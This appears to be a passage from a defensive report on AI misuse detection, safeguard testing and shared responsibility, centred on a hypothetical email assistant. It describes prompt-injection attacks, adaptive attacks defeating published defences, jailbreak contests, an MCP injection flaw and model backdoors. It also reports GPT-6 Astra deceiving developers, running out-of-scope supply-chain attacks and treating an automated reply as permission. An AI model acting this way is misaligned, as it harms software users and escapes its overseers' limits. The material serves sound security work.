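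Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Chinese-linked spies used Gemini to design an automated hacking system that could observe a target and choose its next step. Google disabled the assets involved while the spies were still trying to build the system.

### What misuse reports leave out

Providers can report only the misuse they catch, so their figures may leave out the most skilful attackers. The reports do not give the share of misuse that went undetected.

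The cases in the reports are also selected. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company says the cases in it are its most notable and "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts from a larger number of banned accounts because they had enough detail about them. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They believe this is because attackers were doing more dangerous things with AI, but accept that better detection may have contributed.

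The reports also go out of date quickly. In September 2026, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. The next edition of its report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), came out in November. It included the first case Google had observed of an AI agent turning a security patch into a working attack with no human involvement, according to *Google威脅情報報告*, a news report by Hong Kong's am730. Hindustan Times links that system to activity against French websites.

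Impact is hard to judge from a provider's records. The second campaign in OpenAI's June report criticised US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI put it in Category 1, the lowest on a scale for influence operations, because it stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI rated a Russian operation in Latin America Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Much of the evidence came from reports that the operators wrote for a superior, which gave them a reason to exaggerate their success.

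Outside tips give some idea of what a provider misses. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp. If two organisations search for the same network independently, they can also estimate how much both have missed:

estimated total = (accounts found by the first × accounts found by the second) / accounts found by both

For example, if one organisation finds 60 accounts and the other finds 50, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 150, which leaves 60 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because careless operators are easy for both organisations to find. Providers could also publish the share of cases that began with an outside tip and the time between the first misuse and the ban. Both would be better measures of the quality of monitoring than the number of accounts banned.

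### Privacy and retention

Logs that help detect attacks also contain a lot of information about ordinary people. Microsoft found that nearly one in five health-related Copilot conversations involved someone assessing their own symptoms. It used aggregated data with identifying details removed, which is one way to study usage without having staff read individual conversations.

Anthropic's Clio applies a similar idea to conversations with Claude. A language model summarises each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of the groups. This could reveal hundreds of accounts asking for nearly identical political comments, even if nobody had thought to write a rule for them. Clio is less suited to finding one unusual attacker because it leaves out very small groups to protect privacy. A suspicious group is only a lead, so someone still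 has to examine the accounts before banning anyone.

A platform also has to decide how long to keep its records. If it had deleted its logs after seven days, an investigator who discovered the stolen API key at the end of its three weeks of use would have seen only the last week of activity. But a year of stored conversations would be a very attractive target for thieves.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers after processing them. The provider can still run a classifier during processing and block a request, but it cannot later read what led up to an alert or run a new detection rule on last month's traffic. A customer that wants such a contract therefore needs adequate logs of its own.

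The email assistant's routine log needs only the tool calls and the emails' identifiers and hashes, because the emails themselves are already in the user's mailbox. When an alert goes off, the system saves a full copy of the suspicious email in case the attacker or the assistant deletes it.

### What the platform and the application can see

A platform can compare accounts across all its customers. If the same hidden instruction appears in the inboxes of 50 companies in one day, the platform's filter team may notice, while each application developer sees a single odd email. But the application developer can find out whether the user wanted a message sent and what happened after it went out, which the platform may not know.

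Even a provider that monitors its accounts well can miss part of an operation. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the Russian operators in Latin America using its models to create campaign content, so monitoring only for propaganda would have missed much of their activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes another operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. Help Net Security reports that one Chinese-linked group used a tool to switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex to write attack scripts and phishing messages. Each provider would have seen only some of that work.

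Sharing information between companies helps fill these gaps, as the lead from WhatsApp did. The most useful things to share are the attacker's technical details and method, which other companies can search for without receiving users' conversations.

### Responding to an incident

Before an incident happens, a company needs to decide who can switch off a feature and who calls the customer. In 2025, Microsoft formalised response plans for 13 kinds of AI incident, but the email assistant's developer could start with a plan for one kind.

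Suppose the detection rule flags a session in which a user asked for a summary, the assistant tried to send an email containing a budget figure, and the user pressed "approve".

1. **Contain.** The engineer on duty switches off the sending tool for everyone but leaves summaries running. He saves the hostile email, the log and the current configuration before anything can overwrite them.
2. **Investigate.** He searches for the same hash and the same sequence of actions in other mailboxes. The email reached 14 users. For three of them the assistant tried to send a message, and one approved it. He also searches for reworded versions, since a hash matches only identical text.
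3. **Notify.** The developer tells the affected user and her company exactly what left the mailbox and when. She sends the attack to the platform and the model provider, and checks whether the law requires a formal report.
4. **Repair.** The approval screen showed the recipient's display name, which the attacker had copied from a real colleague. The developer changes it to show the full address and to warn when the address first appeared in an incoming email.
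5. **Retest.** The tester runs the same kind of retest as after the first leak. The engineer then switches the sending tool back on, first for a small group.

The attack then becomes a regression test. The tester also replays it whenever someone changes the logging or the detection rule, to check that the alert still reaches a person.

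## Testing whether the combined safeguards hold

The email assistant now has a filter for incoming mail, a plan that it commits to before reading anything, an approval screen, and a rule that raises an alert when the assistant tries to send something nobody asked for. The team has tested each safeguard on its own. The developer still needs to know how often a hostile email gets past all four, and how much work the assistant can do with all of them switched on.

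### Stating what the safeguards should achieve

Nobody can test the claim that "the assistant resists prompt injection", because almost any result would fit it. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they are meant to stop and what the developer is assuming.
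2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers off the system altogether and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, with outside parties either collecting it or checking it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new attacks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

For the email assistant, the developer might assume the attacker is a stranger who has read a full description of the safeguards and has a month and $5,000 to spend. The attacker can practise on her own copy of the assistant before sending 20 emails to the real user. The developer could then claim that at most 5% of such attackers would get any confidential text out of the mailbox, and that the assistant would still complete at least 95% of the ordinary tasks it completed without safeguards.

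This claim is about attackers rather than emails, which makes it expensive to test. Supporting the 5% figure with 95% confidence would require 59 such attackers to try independently and all fail. If the team can afford only ten and all ten fail, it can rule out only success rates above about 26%, and it should publish that number instead.

### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 1% of attacks get through, but that is correct only if their errors are independent. The general formula is:

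share that both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If the first safeguard misses 10% of attacks and the second misses 60% of those, then 6% of attacks get past both (10% × 60% = 6%). The table shows how this could happen with 1,000 attacks.

| | Second catches | Second misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First catches | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| First misses | 40 | 60 | 100 |
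| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If two safeguards each miss 100 attacks, anywhere from 0 to 100 attacks could get past both, depending on how many of the same attacks both miss. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal that number.

Safeguards that work in similar ways are likely to miss the same attacks. A filter and the model behind it may both miss an injection written like a routine office memo. A rule that checks the recipient's address is less likely to fail on the same emails because it does not depend on the wording.

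Two filters that make the same mistakes let more attacks through than two that make different mistakes, but they also block fewer harmless requests. If each filter blocks 2% of harmless requests, the pair blocks 2% when both block the same requests and 4% when they block entirely different ones. The best pair would miss different attacks but wrongly block the same harmless requests.

To measure how much the safeguards overlap, the team can send the same attacks to each one with blocking turned off and record every verdict. If blocking were on, any email the first safeguard stopped would never reach the later ones. The team then has to turn blocking back on and test again, because combinations of safeguards can create new failures. For example, a filter might delete a suspicious paragraph and leave a misleading fragment on the approval screen.

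Even a measured 6% success rate applies only to the attacks tested. An attacker who can see which emails succeed will study the 60 that got through and write more like them.

### Adaptive attacks on 12 published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. For most of the 12, developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Developers had usually tested such defences with fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

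The researchers' automated attacks repeatedly wrote candidates, scored them and used the best to write the next batch. One method trained a language model through reinforcement learning, and another used a genetic search. A third used gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the model's output. The researchers chose the method they expected to work best against each defence and checked the successful attacks by hand.

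| Type of defence | Defence | What the attacker attempted | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Injection against an agent | Above 95% for each |
| Instructions in the prompt | RPO | Jailbreak | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreak | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Injection that forces a set phrase | 100% |
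| Training on attacks | Meta-SecAlign | Injection against an agent | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Injection | Above 90% for each |
| Filter | PIGuard | Injection | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | Injection | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Injection that replaces one text-sorting task with another | Bypassed in every case |

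The percentages are shares of attacked tasks or requests, not of attempts. The rates had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for Meta-SecAlign with fixed attacks. The hidden checks rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. For example, MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection.

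Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of tests, the genetic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans, since a success by any one participant was enough to count, but it is still a good reason not to rely on automated attacks alone.

The study is strong evidence against trusting results from fixed attacks. It also suggests that PIPETTE's low hijack rates are provisional. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences because the tests differed. None of the 12 defences was a fixed limit on an agent's tools or a design like CaMeL, so the results provide little evidence about those. Nasr and colleagues report that combining several filters did not stop their attacks either, though they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

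### Bans, costs and limited attempts

Real attackers have fewer advantages than Nasr and colleagues assumed. Their attacker had plenty of computing power, and in the tests of filters the search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Wang and colleagues argue that realistic attacks on closed models should assume a limited number of queries, because the company can ban users or patch the flaw during the search. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken at all, not how many resources it would take, but they argue that a defence that fails after a day's work on a cluster of ordinary processors should not count as secure.

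The objection about limited attempts is much stronger for jailbreaks than for indirect prompt injection. A person attempting a jailbreak has to send every attempt through an account that the company can watch. Someone attacking the email assistant can subscribe to the product, practise on her own mailbox and send the victim only the version that works. If the company bans her practice account, she may only have to pay for another subscription.

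Bans and query limits are also safeguards, so a developer who relies on them has to test them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows one way to do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's case concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice with a budget under $30,000 cause large-scale harm.

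Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole project. Paid red-teamers then try to get the safeguarded assistant to answer them, and the developer compares each answer with the one an unprotected model would give. For each red-teamer, the developer can then plot the number of requests fulfilled against time spent.

Frequent bans would interrupt the red-teamers and make the results erratic, so the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty instead. The penalty for each ban is the time a second team needs to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes eight hours, a red-teamer who works for ten hours and triggers three bans is recorded as taking 34 hours.

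The developer then works out how the delay changes an attacker's chance of success:

p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests fulfilled, Q is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards. The function p gives the chance of success after a given time, before or after the developer adds safeguards.

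Suppose a project needs 200 requests at ten a day, which takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, an attacker needs 60 days to have the same chance of success. If 40% of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 60, the safeguards deter seven out of eight of those who would otherwise have completed all 200 requests, even though every request eventually gets an answer.

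The expected harm per year is:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

In this formula, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant and compares the difference with a limit set in advance.

Red teaming continues after release, and the developer has a month to respond if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, and the risk took three months to reach the limit, so a month was fast enough. But Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month period arbitrarily and describe the whole calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. The number of attempts and attackers' patience are especially hard to estimate.

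Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not suit harms that need only a few requests. Leaking a budget figure is one such harm, because there is no long project to slow down. The email assistant's developer can still measure what practice accounts cost an attacker, but her main claim has to be about the chance that an attacker succeeds even once.

### Useful work and repeated repairs

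The team should measure usefulness on the same version of the assistant that it attacks, with the same thresholds. Otherwise, a company could report security at a strict setting and usefulness at a lenient one, although no customer could have both. Some of the ordinary tasks used to measure usefulness should include a hostile email in the inbox.

Each repair needs another round of attacks, and the team has to decide in advance when to stop. If each round has a 30% chance of finding nothing by luck, a team that makes useless repairs and stops at the first clean round has a 76% chance of stopping within four rounds. To guard against this, the team can fix the number of rounds beforehand and report all of them. It can also bring in new attackers for a final test and make no changes afterward.

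Clymer and colleagues add that red-teamers should earn large payments for successful attacks and have no financial interest in the developer that could discourage them. They also say the developer should train on these attacks only through its normal process for patching flaws, so that the safeguards don't become good at resisting only that team's attacks.

### Competitions, bounties and government tests

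Outside testing can supply more attackers than most companies could hire. Gray Swan, a security company, runs the Arena, where people compete for prizes by breaking AI models. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) gives the chief executive's account of the first contest, held in September 2024. Open models from Chinese companies often failed within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled participants could usually break them within about a day.

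Gray Swan relaunched the Arena for agents in October 2026 with a contest in indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes. Models in the public Arena have their guardrails on, so the results should be closer to what a customer would experience than results from models without guardrails. In private arenas, vetted participants who have signed confidentiality agreements sometimes attack models without guardrails.

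The Arena community grew to about 15,000 people, but that figure counts Discord members rather than active attackers. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. According to Kahn, however, attacking agents requires more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, so fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models. A falling success rate could therefore mean that the models have improved or that fewer participants know how to attack them. A contest organiser could help tell these apart by including an older model as a fixed comparison.

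Bug bounties pay people who report flaws and can run for as long as a product is on sale. Clymer and colleagues suggest using one as a continuous test of safeguards. They also propose that developers buy jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. The price would also be useful evidence, because if a working jailbreak sells for $500, anyone who can buy it can get past the safeguards for $500 or less.

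A bounty may receive no reports because no one took part, so the company should publish how many people tried and for how long, as Anthropic did for its prototype classifiers. A bounty's rules, such as OpenAI's 50% threshold for attacks on agents, also limit what it finds.

Government testers can work with a model before release and have no product to sell, though they depend on companies for access. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes two years of such tests up to December 2025. The time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. But every system they tested was still vulnerable to some bypass.

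Several hours is not long for an attacker planning a project that takes weeks. A novice would probably need longer than AISI's experts, unless someone else shared a working jailbreak. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the time a person needs to find one may no longer be the right measure.

### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

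Government tests do not always measure the product that customers receive. In September 2026, AISI reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release with the cyber classifiers (filters that screen for hacking) switched off. OpenAI says that AISI had disabled them in an earlier exercise to measure a model's underlying capability.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Such an attack puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Astra's targets were outside the scope of its task. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

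Astra still completed some of these attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local systems. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. This is good evidence that a developer should not rely on written limits, or on the model's habit of asking for permission, to keep such an agent within scope.

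The 29.2% is not the failure rate of the released product, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. Estimating that rate requires knowing what share of these attacks the safeguards miss. If they missed 10%, about 2.9% of runs would still end in a completed attack, and if they missed 60%, about 17.5% would. A general score for the classifiers would not be enough, since they might do unusually well or badly on the attacks Astra chooses.

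Astra may also have noticed signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently, which makes the results less certain. How it compares with Sol depends on the test. Astra looked much worse than Sol in AISI's test but better in a separate simulation cited in a blog post by the security vendor Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. That simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol.

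AISI's December 2026 test left out even more of the defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The test is still alarming evidence of what could happen if someone removed or defeated the safeguards.

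### Reading a published robustness figure

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Until there is one, a buyer can put these questions to the company that publishes a figure:

- **What did the testers attack?** It could have been the bare model, one filter or the complete product. Check that the version and settings match those on sale.
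- **What counted as success?** Find out whether the harm actually happened, and whether the percentage refers to attempts, tasks or attackers.
- **Could the attackers adapt?** They should have known how the defence worked and had time to learn from failures. A low rate against a fixed list may say nothing about new attacks.
- **What resources did they have?** Look for the number of people, hours and attempts, the computing budget, and whether bans applied.
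- **How large was the test?** A result of zero needs an upper limit beside it, and repeated attempts by one person are not independent evidence.
- **Did anyone measure the combined rate?** If the company multiplied the miss rates of separate safeguards, ask for a test with all of them on.
- **How much useful work remained?** The false-positive rate and the share of ordinary tasks completed should come from the same settings as the security result.
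- **Who ran the test, and who paid?** Ask whether the testers could publish a bad result, and whether the company has left out any rounds.
- **What has changed since?** A new model, tool, permission or filter setting means that someone has to run the test again.

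## How providers, platforms and application developers divide the work

A buyer may find that no single company can answer all those questions. One company makes the model behind the email assistant, a second runs the platform that provides access to the model, a third develops the assistant, and a fourth employs the people who use it. Each can make fixes that the others cannot.

### Who can do what

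The model provider can retrain the model, the platform can filter traffic and ban accounts across all its customers, and the application developer controls the assistant's tools, data and interface. The deployer, the organisation that adopts the assistant, trains its staff and decides which employees may use the assistant and which mailboxes it may open.

One company may fill several of these roles. Microsoft trains models, runs the Foundry platform and sells Copilot, and its engineers use GitHub Copilot.

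The table lists an owner for each of five typical findings and what the other parties can contribute. The owner is the party that, in our judgement, can do most to prevent the harm.

| Finding | Model provider | Platform | Application developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak for weapons questions | Owner: retrains the model and warns the platforms that host it | Adds a filter and looks for accounts that used the jailbreak | Adds the attack to her regression tests | Reports any use by staff |
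| An injected email that makes the assistant send data out | Trains the model on the attack | Improves its filter and looks for the same email at other customers | Owner: restricts the sending tool | Finds out who received the email |
| A tool that can open every mailbox | Can do little | Offers agent identities with narrow permissions | Owner: cuts the tool's access to what the user can see | Withdraws any access it granted too broadly |
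| A user who keeps asking for help with hacking | Supplies signs of misuse to look for | Owner: restricts that user | Identifies users to the platform and stops banned ones from returning | Investigates, if the user is an employee |
| Staff who use the assistant to screen job applicants | Documents the model's known weaknesses | Can do little | States which uses she has tested | Owner: stops the practice or assesses it properly |

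The owner will not always act first. A platform can often filter a universal jailbreak long before the provider has a retrained model ready, but if the provider treats the filter as a complete fix, anyone who reaches the model by another route is still exposed.

### Microsoft's Standard, cards and framework

Microsoft recently rebuilt its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules for its AI work. According to Microsoft, a Developer Chapter now covers the models, platform services and applications it builds, including custom systems for customers. The Standard's first Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its staff or offers through its websites and products.

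The Developer Chapter has core requirements for each layer and extra ones for particular cases, such as agents. Under the Deployer Chapter, a team starts with the original developer's documentation and checks whether Microsoft restricts the planned use. Restricted uses cannot go ahead, and sensitive ones need a review. The team then assesses the risks of its own use, records which risks remain and why it is proceeding, and trains the people who will supervise the application. These supervisors must be able to override or halt the application.

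This is a good list for any deployer, but its weakness is that teams report problems to the original developer only "where appropriate". A flaw that looks minor in one company's use may be serious in another's, and the team that finds it has little way of knowing that.

The Standard binds Microsoft but not its customers. Microsoft has published 20 application and platform cards for customers since January 2026. The cards describe a product's limits and safety components, separate Microsoft's responsibilities from the steps customers can take, and explain how an application owner's choices affect the product's behaviour. Microsoft can tell the email assistant's developer in a card that she has to restrict her own tools, but cannot force her to.

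Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, updated in February 2026, covers model capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. It commits Microsoft to giving those who build on its models information about performance and responsible use, along with suggested tests for the finished system. The documentation summarizes the evaluation results and safeguards. It may also name tasks that a dangerous project would require but the model reliably fails at.

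Microsoft also identifies "residual risks" that depend on where and how people use a model, such as discrimination, and says that those who integrate and deploy the model will probably have to do further testing and mitigation. This division is fair because Microsoft cannot test a product, such as a recruitment tool, before someone builds it. But a summary saying that a model resists most attacks is not much use for regression testing, because it doesn't give developers the attacks to run against their own products.

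The framework also covers changes to a model after its release. Microsoft checks again for early signs of dangerous capabilities if it fine-tunes its own or another company's model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If it does not know how much was used for another company's model, it sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations. Much less training can change how a model responds to attacks, so application developers who fine-tune a model should rerun their security tests even far below that threshold.

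### What OpenAI asks of developers

OpenAI asks developers to label each request with a safety identifier that stays the same for a given end user. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, this helps OpenAI and the developer trace misuse to one person and makes it less likely that one user's behaviour will disrupt access for everyone else.

Developers have a strong reason to supply user identifiers, because OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the models concerned if it detects enough suspicious hacking activity. Identifiers allow OpenAI to cut off only the user responsible. Otherwise the whole organisation may lose access, and one person's misuse could shut down the email assistant for thousands of others.

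In a clear case of misuse, OpenAI blocks the user's identifier from all future GPT-5 requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company currently cannot unblock an identifier. The developer is responsible for preventing the blocked person from opening a new account, and her organisation can lose access altogether after repeated violations. OpenAI also runs its checks on fine-tuned models, so a developer cannot avoid them by fine-tuning.

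This arrangement is harsh on people whom a classifier flags by mistake. If a harmless request is repeatedly blocked by OpenAI, the developer can send OpenAI's support team the exact message, the model, the time and the request ID. Clicking "thumbs down" on a reply does not immediately remove a check on an account.

OpenAI also has alerts for agents that may have accessed or transferred data, or destroyed something, without the user intending it. The leaked budget figure would fit this type of alert. But OpenAI warns that an alert marking a request as paused does not confirm that the response stopped. Customers with zero-retention contracts do not get a description of what went wrong. The developer therefore needs her own log to find out whether the message left the mailbox.

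### One company's model on another's platform

Cloud platforms also sell access to models from other companies, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible for what. During Claude's preview on Foundry, it ran on Anthropic's machines, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* described the link with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as a commercial one for billing and access. Virtualization Review's *As Fable, Mythos Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports that in the full release, Azure processes the requests, but Anthropic is the data processor (the company that handles customers' data on their behalf) and guarantees the level of service.

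Anthropic now offers some models with either kind of hosting, and Foundry defaults to Azure where both exist. Two customers using the same Claude model could therefore have their users' emails processed on different companies' machines. The email assistant's developer should find out before an incident which company would hold the logs.

She should also find out whose filters apply. On one page, Microsoft says its default safety settings cover all Foundry models except audio ones. On another, Microsoft limits its guardrails to models "sold by Azure", while customers subscribe to Claude through the Azure Marketplace. Sending a few test attacks through the finished product would be a better way to find out than relying on either page.

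### Which safeguards a customer can weaken

A product can be less protected than its platform's defaults suggest, because customers can change many of them.

| Safeguard | Default | Who can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry's text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | Block medium and high severity in requests and answers | Any customer can change the threshold, but switching a filter off requires Microsoft's approval |
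| Prompt Shields, Microsoft's attack detector | On | Any customer can switch it off |
| Content filters on serverless endpoints in the older Foundry portal | On, at medium severity for text and low for images | Any customer can switch them off for an endpoint |
| Harmful-content protection in Copilot Chat | On | A user can switch it off within a conversation if the administrator allows it |
| OpenAI's restrictions on risky biology requests | On | Researchers at approved organisations may be able to apply for trusted access |

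The first row combines the current rules with Microsoft's description of the default filter. Approval was not open to everyone in late 2025, when Microsoft accepted applications for full control only from "managed customers" and was not admitting new ones. The same rules let any customer switch off Prompt Shields, the protection against hostile emails, without the permission required to remove the violence filter. This makes some sense because an application with no access to outside material has less need of an injection filter. For an email assistant, though, it leaves the more important safeguard less protected against a careless change.

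Serverless endpoints let a customer use a model without managing the computers it runs on. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* warns that the built-in filter works only if the application connects through one programming interface. Developers who use a different interface have no filter unless they add one themselves. In Copilot Chat, by contrast, Microsoft lets the deployer's administrator make the final decision.

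When a developer assigns a guardrail to an agent in Foundry, it completely replaces the guardrail on the underlying model. A guardrail can scan the user's request, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final answer. In an example from Microsoft, a model has a violence filter on requests and answers. The agent built on it has a violence filter with a different threshold, but Foundry does not scan the agent's tool calls or their responses for violence.

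The hostile email reaches the email assistant through the tool's response. The developer has to turn on detection of indirect attacks there, which is a separate setting from detection of attacks by the user. Scanning of tool responses is still a preview feature. Foundry's guardrails do not yet support spotlighting for agents, so she would have to add spotlighting herself.

Microsoft's documentation labels two of its filter settings the wrong way round. Microsoft describes "Low" as flagging content of low severity and above, which makes it the stricter setting, but labels it "least restrictive". It describes "High" as flagging only the most severe content, but labels it "most restrictive". A developer who chose "High" for a children's product because of its label would get the weakest filter. Testing the filter with a few mildly violent sentences would reveal the mistake.

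### Findings and updates that stop at a company's edge

Providers have reasons to keep successful attacks secret, since an attack that works against one product may work against hundreds, and someone could leak it before the fix is ready. Microsoft and other leading developers have agreed to share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the developer of a small email assistant is not a member. A provider could run its attacks on a test copy of her product and give her the results without revealing the attacks.

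Providers also need to hear about flaws from developers and outside researchers. OpenAI has a disclosure programme for flaws that developers notice, and Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a portal where outside researchers can report them. Microsoft's product teams must also have repeatable ways to collect feedback after release and act on it. These channels work best when the person reporting a flaw already knows who is responsible for it.

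Model updates can also make test results out of date. The email assistant may pass every test on Monday and run on a new version of the model on Tuesday. The new version is usually better on average but can be worse in some respects, as AISI found when GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets far more often than an older OpenAI model. Microsoft's framework requires a new check for dangerous capabilities at least every six months for the models it covers, which is much too slow for a product whose model changes every few weeks. The developer should stay on one model version where the platform allows it, and ask for enough notice to rerun her tests before the platform retires that version.

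### When there is no platform in between

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. If the email assistant's developer runs one on her own machines, no platform filters the traffic, keeps logs or bans accounts, so she has to do this herself. The provider can release a safer version, but it cannot make anyone install it or take back the old one. An attacker with a copy can practise attacks for as long as he likes without anyone seeing, and can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

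She does gain some control. She can retrain the model on her own red-team findings, use its activations to detect injections, and keep the same version for years. This may suit a company with skilled staff, but a small team would have to take on work that a platform would otherwise do for many customers.

The developer also has to decide whether to trust the file she downloads. Someone could have trained the model to have a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Microsoft's researchers found that fragments of the phrase can be enough to activate a backdoor, and they built a scanner that looks for likely triggers. Ordinary red teaming could easily miss a backdoor, because the testers would have to guess part of the phrase.

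Some platforms, including Foundry, host open-weight models, which restores the filters and logs for their customers but not for anyone who runs the same model elsewhere. When a red team finds a problem in an open-weight model, therefore, no single party can protect every user from it.

### The dispute over MCP

In April 2026, OX Security published a complaint about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic created MCP in 2024 and, as Tom's Hardware reports, gave it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025. By then it was already becoming the industry's common standard.

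MCP can start a tool as a program on the same machine as the application, using a command from the application's settings. If outsiders can change those settings, they can choose what the machine runs. OX Security argued that Anthropic's official software kits did nothing to prevent this, and that every developer who built on them therefore inherited the risk.

TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026) describes how an attacker could combine the flaw with prompt injection. In the coding tool Windsurf, hidden instructions on a web page could get the AI assistant to change the settings file, and the new command ran without the user's approval. OX Security found that other coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, were also vulnerable, but only if the user took some action.

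OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* says the researchers repeatedly asked Anthropic to fix the problem at its source. They proposed that the kits run only commands from an approved list or a fixed declaration. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". Microsoft and LangChain, which makes a popular kit for building agents, also said it was working as designed. They argued that MCP should leave developers free to decide what to run.

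OX Security says that Anthropic considered the design a secure default and made developers responsible for checking their inputs. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* cautions that this is the researchers' wording, and that the only word Anthropic put on record is "expected". OX Security told Anthropic that it planned to publish, and Anthropic did not object.

The researchers then contacted the affected projects one at a time. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports more than 30 separate disclosures and says that the team ran commands on six live services with paying customers. OX Security's list of ten vulnerable products marked three as patched, one as carrying a warning and six only as "reported". The company, which sells protection against this kind of flaw, estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable, but it found only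 about 7,000 on the public internet.

Both sides have a point. A protocol for starting local programs has to be able to start them. An approved list would not have solved everything, since one of the ten products already had one and the researchers bypassed it by adding options to a permitted command. But the seven products without a recorded patch are good evidence against leaving the repair to each project. If 200 projects each had an independent 95% chance of fixing the flaw, about ten would still be vulnerable, and the chance of all 200 fixing it would be about one in 28,500.

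The best compromise would probably have been for the kits to block unfamiliar commands unless a developer deliberately allowed them. That would have preserved the flexibility and protected people who had never thought about the risk. Applications would still need a sandbox. The standard's transfer to a foundation also made it less clear who should decide, since Anthropic no longer owned it alone and Microsoft helps to maintain it.

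### Who should carry most of the burden

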